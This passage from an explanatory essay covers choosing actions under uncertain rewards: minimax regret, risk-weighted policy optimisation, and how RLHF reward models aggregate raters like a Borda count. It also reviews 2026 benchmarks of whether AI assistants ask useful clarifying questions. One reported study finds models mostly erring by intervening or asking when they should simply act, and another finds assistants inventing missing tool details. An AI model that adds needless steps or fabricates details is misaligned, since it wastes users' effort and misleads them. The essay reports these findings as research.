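In 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, the program reduced its maximum regret to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average. It had then found a policy that was certain to be optimal, although the bounds on the rewards were still at 68% of their original total width. A simpler strategy, always asking about the reward with the widest bounds, shrank the total width to 16% but lowered regret more slowly. In a larger problem about sharing computing resources between two servers, the program brought its regret close to zero after asking about 12% of the 900 unknown rewards.

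Much of the uncertainty that remains after learning may therefore be harmless, because the same policy is best under all the rewards that are still possible. But calculating regret exactly was practical only for small problems, and the guarantee depends on the true rewards lying within the initial bounds.

### Mixing the average with the worst cases

Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, look for a compromise between the average and caution. They maximise

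λ × (average value) + (1 − λ) × (average over the worst cases),

where λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 1, this is ordinary averaging. In the earlier table, using the worst tenth, the risky plan scores 4λ − 50(1 − λ), which is more than 3 only if λ is above about 98%.

Earlier work had solved this for small problems with known rules. Javed and colleagues adapted the solution to standard reinforcement learning, to handle continuous movement in unfamiliar surroundings. In one test, a simulated robot could take a short cut through a grey area. Crossing it was worth 5 on average but had a 5% chance of being worth −500. With a high λ the robot went straight through, and with a low λ it avoided the area almost entirely. With λ at 0, training became unstable, and the policy was worse than the one for λ = 0.2 both on average and in the worst cases.

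They also tested robots that had to infer the reward from people's demonstrations. One robot had to collect rubbish in a white area and stay out of the grey border. It saw three pairs of demonstrations and learned which one in each pair was better. The better demonstrations also tended to include more time in the white area, so the robot couldn't tell whether being there was good in itself.

The cautious method collected 8.4 pieces of rubbish per trial and spent 0.1 steps in the grey border. A method that used the average reward collected 1.6 pieces and spent 1.2 steps in the border. A method that used the single most likely reward collected 2.6 pieces. In a boxing game, the cautious method scored 23.9, and no other method scored above 1.7.

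These results don't contradict the theorem that the average reward gives the best expected result, because that expectation is over all the rewards in the posterior, and each experiment had only one true reward. In the rubbish task, the average reward gave about equal weight to being in the white area and to collecting rubbish, so the posterior was misleading and caution helped to correct for it. Javed and colleagues also reported the cautious method's results for the best λ, which was 0.8 for the rubbish task and 0.3 for the boxing task. A robot that didn't know the true reward couldn't have chosen λ this way.

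### Does caution count risk twice?

An expected-utility maximiser would object that utilities already include a person's attitude to risk. Suppose Harriet is cautious with money and assigns utilities of 0 to nothing, 1 to £1, 5 to £25 and 10 to £100. An even chance of £100 or nothing is then worth as much to her as £25 for certain. If Robbie applied the worst-tenth rule to these utilities, it would count her caution twice. The gamble would score 0, so Robbie would take £1 for certain instead.

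The objection is convincing when the risk concerns what will happen to someone whose preferences Robbie knows, but weaker when Robbie doesn't know the preferences. Harriet's attitude to money determines how she would choose between gambles on money, but the common scale determines how to weigh a loss under one guess about her tastes against a gain under another. If the scale comes from her own judgements about such comparisons, as Houlding proposes, the objection applies again. If a designer picked the scale, the numbers don't reflect anyone's attitude to this kind of risk.

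The main argument for caution is that nobody knows the probabilities well enough. The risky plan in the table has a higher average than the safe one only if the chance of harm is below 7/60, or about 11.7%. Robbie's estimate is 10%, which in the tea example came entirely from an assumption about how often people choose what they want. If the true chance were 20%, the risky plan would average −2, and Robbie would never find out that its estimate was wrong, because no evidence can resolve this uncertainty.

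A defender of averaging can reply that doubts about a probability belong in the probability. If Robbie thinks the chance of harm is equally likely to be 5% or 20%, it should use 12.5% and choose the safe plan without any special rule. This is right if Robbie's errors aren't biased in favour of the plan it chooses. But a machine that compares thousands of plans will tend to pick one that its prior overrates, just as the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize. This bias matters more when the machine is better at searching.

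Mistakes about one person's preferences also don't even out over time. If Robbie served 100 people with unrelated preferences and chose the risky plan once for each, about 90 would gain 10 and 10 would lose 50, for a total gain of about 400. If it makes the same choice 100 times for Harriet and can't learn from the results, there is a 90% chance that she gains 1,000 and a 10% chance that she loses 5,000. The expected total is still 400, but the outcome now depends on whether a single guess is right. An expected-utility maximiser should still take the risky plan if utilities add up like this, although a loss of 5,000 may well be worse than 100 separate losses of 50.

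So averaging is the right rule when the probabilities and the scale come from good evidence, as they might for an assistant choosing restaurants for a regular customer. When they are largely guesses and the possible harm is severe, a designer has good reason to give more weight to bad cases. This requires a safe option to compare them with, and doing nothing isn't always safe, as in the example of the diseased pear tree.

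None of these rules would have protected Harriet's wallpaper. Once Robbie had learned that she preferred green to red, painting the house green was worth 100 under every objective it still considered possible, so the average and the worst tenth were both 100 and the regret was zero.

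## Do today's AI assistants ask when asking would help?

The assistants that most people use, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are large language models. Unlike Robbie, they don't start out with explicit probabilities for what a particular user wants. They get much of their objective from many people's judgements during training. Experiments are needed to find out whether they then ask a user about her own wishes.

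### One reward model for many people

In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which gives each answer a number r. The usual fitting method assumes that a rater prefers answer a to answer b with probability

exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))),

and finds the numbers that make the raters' actual choices most likely. If 80% of raters prefer a, for instance, r(a) comes out about 1.4 higher than r(b). Developers then hold the reward model fixed and train the assistant to give answers that score highly.

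The reward model is given the prompt and the answer, but not who the rater was. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information "hidden context". They prove that, with enough data, the reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over all the alternatives. So the reward model averages people's votes rather than their utilities.

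### Why votes can differ from average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that helps students apply to college. Suppose 80% of its users come from richer families and are slightly bored by hearing about Pell Grants, which help poorer students pay for college. Mentioning the grants has a value of −1 for these users and 20 for the other 20%, so its average value is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2. But 80% of raters would prefer an answer that leaves the grants out, so the assistant would learn not to mention them.

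People with strong preferences can also lose when everyone's choices are partly random. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, consider an option that 70% of people like slightly more than the alternative, by 1, and the other 30% like much less. If the 30% like it less by 10, its average value relative to the alternative is 0.7 − 3 = −2.3. The 70% choose it about 73% of the time and the others almost never do, so it wins about 51% of comparisons and the reward model scores it higher than the alternative. It would still score higher if the 30% liked it less by 1,000.

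Sometimes the comparisons don't contain enough information to find the average utility. Suppose half the raters are the carrot lovers from the cake example and half are the sponge lovers. Each type ranks chocolate between the other two cakes, so every cake wins half its comparisons and the reward model scores all three the same. Chocolate has the highest average utility, at 6, against 5 for each of the others. If it were worth only 1 to both types, it would have the lowest, but the raters would make the same choices. No method that uses only those choices can be right in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this limit in general.

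A Borda ranking also depends on which other answers the raters compare. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people prefer red to green and green to blue, while three prefer blue to red and red to green. Across all pairs, red wins 7 comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so a reward model would favour red. If green were removed, blue would beat red by 3 to 2.

Votes and averages agree in some cases, such as when raters' utilities vary independently around each answer's average, with the same distribution for every answer. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) also gives a limit on how far the Borda winner can fall short of the best option when utilities run from 0 to 1. If someone who values two options at 1 and 0 picks the better one 73% of the time, the best option's average utility is at most 1.2 times the winner's. If they pick it 99.3% of the time, the limit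 rises to about 6.4.

Aouad and colleagues propose a fitting method that uses only the majority's preferred answer in each pair. This gives the right ranking if utilities are spread symmetrically around their average. In simulations based on real users, it reduced disagreement with the average preference from 12% to 8%. But utilities aren't symmetric in the Pell Grant case or in their own 70–30 example, and in both the majority prefers the worse option.

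Siththaranjan and colleagues instead predict a range of scores for each answer. They used data in which some raters had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, without telling the model which criterion each rater had used. On prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model preferred that answer 25% of the time. Scoring each answer near the bottom of its range, at the 1st percentile, lowered this to 13%. The cautious version recognised helpful answers almost as well (66% against 68%).

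### Can an assistant with a fixed reward model still ask?

Even a correct average over people would leave out what a particular user could say about herself. But an assistant can still ask under a fixed reward model. The model scores each reply given the conversation so far, so it could score a question higher than a direct answer before the user has explained what she wants, and lower afterwards. This is an example of ranking whole histories, as described in an earlier section.

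However, the raters' choices would have to support such scores. A rater who compares only the next message sees the nuisance of a question but not the better answer it might lead to.

Assistants often asked too little in earlier tests reviewed in *AgentAbstain* (2026). In one benchmark of ten language models, the problem grew worse as conversations got longer. In another, assistants tended to invent missing details that they needed to use a tool. Telling a model to ask doesn't reliably make it ask well. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that prompted models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to be useful. They therefore trained a model with two rewards, one based on how much the user's reply raises the probability of the right answer and the other on whether the request was ambiguous.

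### How a language model can calculate the value of a question

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, have developed a method that needs no further training. Suppose a language model is diagnosing a patient, and a correct diagnosis is worth 10. The method works as follows:

1. The model gives each possible illness a probability, such as 60% for flu and 40% for a cold.
2. It calculates the value of acting now. Diagnosing flu is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.
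3. For each candidate question, it predicts how a patient with each illness would answer. It might expect 90% of flu patients and 20% of cold patients to report a fever, which makes the overall chance of a "yes" 62%.
4. It adds each imagined answer to the conversation and estimates the probabilities again. After a "yes", flu might be 87% likely, and after a "no", a cold might be 84% likely. Diagnosing after the answer is then worth 0.62 × 8.7 + 0.38 × 8.4 = 8.6.
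5. It subtracts the value of acting now and the cost of the question. If a question costs 0.3, the result is 8.6 − 6 − 0.3 = 2.3. The model asks the question with the highest result if that is above zero, and otherwise gives its diagnosis. After a real answer, it starts again.

If a correct answer were worth only 1, as in a guessing game, the same probabilities would give 0.86 − 0.6 − 0.3 = −0.04, and the model should guess. If it instead followed a rule of asking until it was 80% confident, it would act the same way in both cases.

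Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The tasks were guessing one of 100 animals, diagnosing one of 15 diseases, predicting which of three flights a traveller would prefer, and shopping online from a request with details removed. They compared the method with four rivals: never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide whether to ask, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. The new method did at least as well as the best-tuned rival in 18 of 20 comparisons. The next table gives Gemini's scores on a mixture of animals and diseases.

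| Cost per question | Value-of-information method | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 (confidence threshold) |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 (confidence threshold) |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 (fixed number) |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 (confidence threshold) |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never asking) |

When questions were penalized most heavily, the method did worse than never asking. With accurate estimates, it should do at least as well on average, so the model probably overestimated the value of its questions. Step 4 may be part of the reason. Good's theorem requires the probabilities after each possible answer to average back to the earlier ones, and a language model's new estimates aren't guaranteed to do so. The model's probabilities were also less reliable for diseases than for animals.

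### Asking first or being corrected later

An assistant can also learn by acting and letting the user correct it. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) treat a conversation as an assistance game. Their method, REVOIR, compares asking first with answering now and being corrected. It generates several guesses at what the user wants, simulates her reply under each, and applies a penalty when messages exceed the number of words she is willing to read or write.

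They first tested it on ambiguous questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has one answer for the 1947 film and another for the 1994 remake. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B and the largest word budget, REVOIR asked 5.6 questions per conversation when its first answer was final. When a simulated user could correct it, it asked 2.6 questions and received 1.3 corrections, and its answers were about as good. A rival method that asked questions until its uncertainty fell below a threshold asked 3.9 when its first answer was final and 9.9 when the user could correct it.

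Longer reasoning was no substitute for this calculation. When GPT-5.4-mini decided for itself whether to ask, more reasoning led it to ask less but did not consistently improve its answers. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often handled the ambiguity by listing the actor from each version of the film. When it reasoned for longer, its direct answers scored higher than those of the methods that asked questions. Like the chocolate cake, a list of this kind is acceptable whatever the user meant, though the scoring rules did not account for the extra reading.

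In the second test, a simulated household assistant prepared meals for people with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. Using Llama-3.1-70B and examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% of new users' preferences. A model that earlier researchers had trained to ask satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied 49.5%, about the same as an assistant that always asked, but it asked only an eleventh as many questions.

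### Do assistants ask about the facts that matter?

In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) measure how much each missing fact matters. Their benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and scheduling nurses. The assistant gets a request and incomplete records, and can question an operator who knows the missing facts. Since the rules and costs of each task are fully specified, an optimisation program can calculate each fact's value. This value is the largest regret the assistant could still face if it followed the minimax regret rule without knowing whether the fact holds.

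A fact can affect the result without being worth asking about. In a task about blending sweets, the true prices of two syrups each lower the profit, but only one changes the best recipe. Some facts are useful only in combination, like the two friends' opinions of durian. In a task about shared rides, a 25-minute limit on each ride makes no difference by itself, but it changes the best plan once the other facts are known.

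Tang and colleagues paired many of the useful facts with a "twin", a similar fact that doesn't change the best plan. For example, the first vehicle's 10:00 return deadline changes the best plan, but the second vehicle's 10:40 deadline doesn't. They tested four models with a simulated operator.

| Model | Questions per task | First plans that were impossible to carry out | Useful facts learned before the first plan | Twins learned before the first plan |
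|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 3% | 0% |

When the models received all the facts at the start, only 5–28% of their plans were impossible, so their main difficulty was finding out what they needed to know. Asking more questions didn't solve this problem. On 17 of the larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task but learned 37% of the useful facts and 39% of the twins.

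The models could revise a rejected plan twice, which hid much of their failure to ask. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions, yet its share of impossible plans fell from 98% to 58% after revisions. The rules also made asking harder than it often is in practice, because the operator answered only questions about specific objects. A real dispatcher would probably give a useful answer to "Is there anything else I should know?"

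### Missing facts and missing preferences

Ask2Decide mainly tests missing facts. Only 21 of its 235 hidden items change the objective, and the rest change a number, a rule or what is available. The animals and diseases in Dong and colleagues' tests are also facts, and an ambiguous question about a film leaves out what the user is referring to. The tests with flights, shopping and household preferences are closer to Russell's uncertainty about objectives.

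Preferences are harder to ask about. A dispatcher knows when a vehicle has to be back, but a traveller may never have considered how much she would pay to avoid a stopover. Questions about preferences are also harder to score, because a question's value depends on the common scale used to compare the candidate preferences.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, directly test how assistants handle missing preferences. In one kind of task, a group is choosing a flat and one comparison between two options is missing. The assistant should ask about it only if the answer could change the choice. Other tasks leave the group's objective unclear or set requirements that no option meets. GPT-6-Astra made the right decision in 93% of 4,320 tasks. Of its 321 errors, 303 came in tasks where it should simply have acted. Claude-5-Sonnet made 468 of its 551 errors in such tasks.

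These models usually erred by intervening too often, whereas those in Ask2Decide failed to ask about what mattered. This is probably because Li and colleagues' tasks make the gap visible and offer asking as an option, while Ask2Decide leaves the model to work out what it doesn't know. Prompt wording also matters. In a further test with matched pairs of tasks, where only one task in each pair required a question or a changed requirement, GPT-6-Astra got both right 77% of the time, rising to 98% when the prompt spelled out what a response should contain.

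Models do worse when nobody tells them they are missing information. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) tested whether language models could identify a person's goals when that person had planned around mistaken beliefs about a robot. The models rarely asked questions unprompted, and when unsure they often added goals the person didn't have. Asking helped significantly in some conditions but not all.

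Which questions seem worth asking also depends on the model. In *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, De Lima and Yang (2026) had 11 open-weight models score short arguments on whether they were worth pursuing for a given purpose. Most correlations between the models' scores were between 0.2 and 0.6. In simulated 100-step interviews about a person's opinions, Phi-4-mini covered 23 topics on average and Qwen2.5-14B covered 45.

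Some of the larger models avoided returning to opinions the interviewee had already confirmed, but only when the prompt said that repetition was less valuable; seeing the earlier answers wasn't enough. We can't tell from the study which model asked better questions, because the interviewee's answers were effectively coin tosses and no decision depended on them.

### Simulated users and real people

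In most of these conversations, a language model played the user. This lets researchers repeat a test thousands of times and know exactly what the "user" wants, so they can measure whether an assistant's questions uncover it. It doesn't show whether a real person would understand the questions, know the answers or mind being asked. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026) found that a simulated home assistant more often satisfied users who put comfort first than users who wanted devices to run for less time. Because the users were simulated, the paper presents this finding as a hypothesis, not as evidence about real users' satisfaction.

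Simulated users also behave differently from the people they imitate. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) simulated people based on their recorded sessions with coding assistants, then asked those people how accurate the simulations were. Some said their simulation wrote more formally or at greater length than they did, or kept insisting on something they would have dropped.

Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions. After a wrong plan, people left out the fact needed to correct it in 43% of their replies, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated operator. Testing with the ordinary simulator could make an assistant seem better at recovering from mistakes than it is. After Tang and colleagues adjusted their simulator to match people's behavior, it left out the fact 48% of the time. But the participants read the facts from notes, so the sessions show how people pass on facts, not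 how well they know their own preferences.

The simulated user in REVOIR's tests was fairly realistic by one measure. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked volunteers to read conversations and judge whether the last answer would have satisfied them. The volunteers agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, but it had accepted 7 of the 15 answers that they found unsatisfactory.

One experiment suggests that asking questions can have a downside that these methods don't account for. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing and installing a smart lock. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone then received recommendations, some of which broke a stated requirement, such as having the lock installed within a week.

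Participants who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. But they spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were especially likely to accept mistakes in parts of the decision that the questions had covered. Their recommendations were also tailored to their answers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a more personal reply.

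REVOIR relies on the user to notice a bad answer and correct it, so this effect could change its decisions. Suppose a question improves an answer by 2 on average, and one answer in ten contains a mistake that causes the user a loss of 30 if she misses it. If she catches half of such mistakes without the question but only 40% after it, asking adds an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.1 × 30 = 0.3, and the assistant should still ask. If the mistake causes a loss of 300, the added expected loss is 3, and she would be better off without the question.
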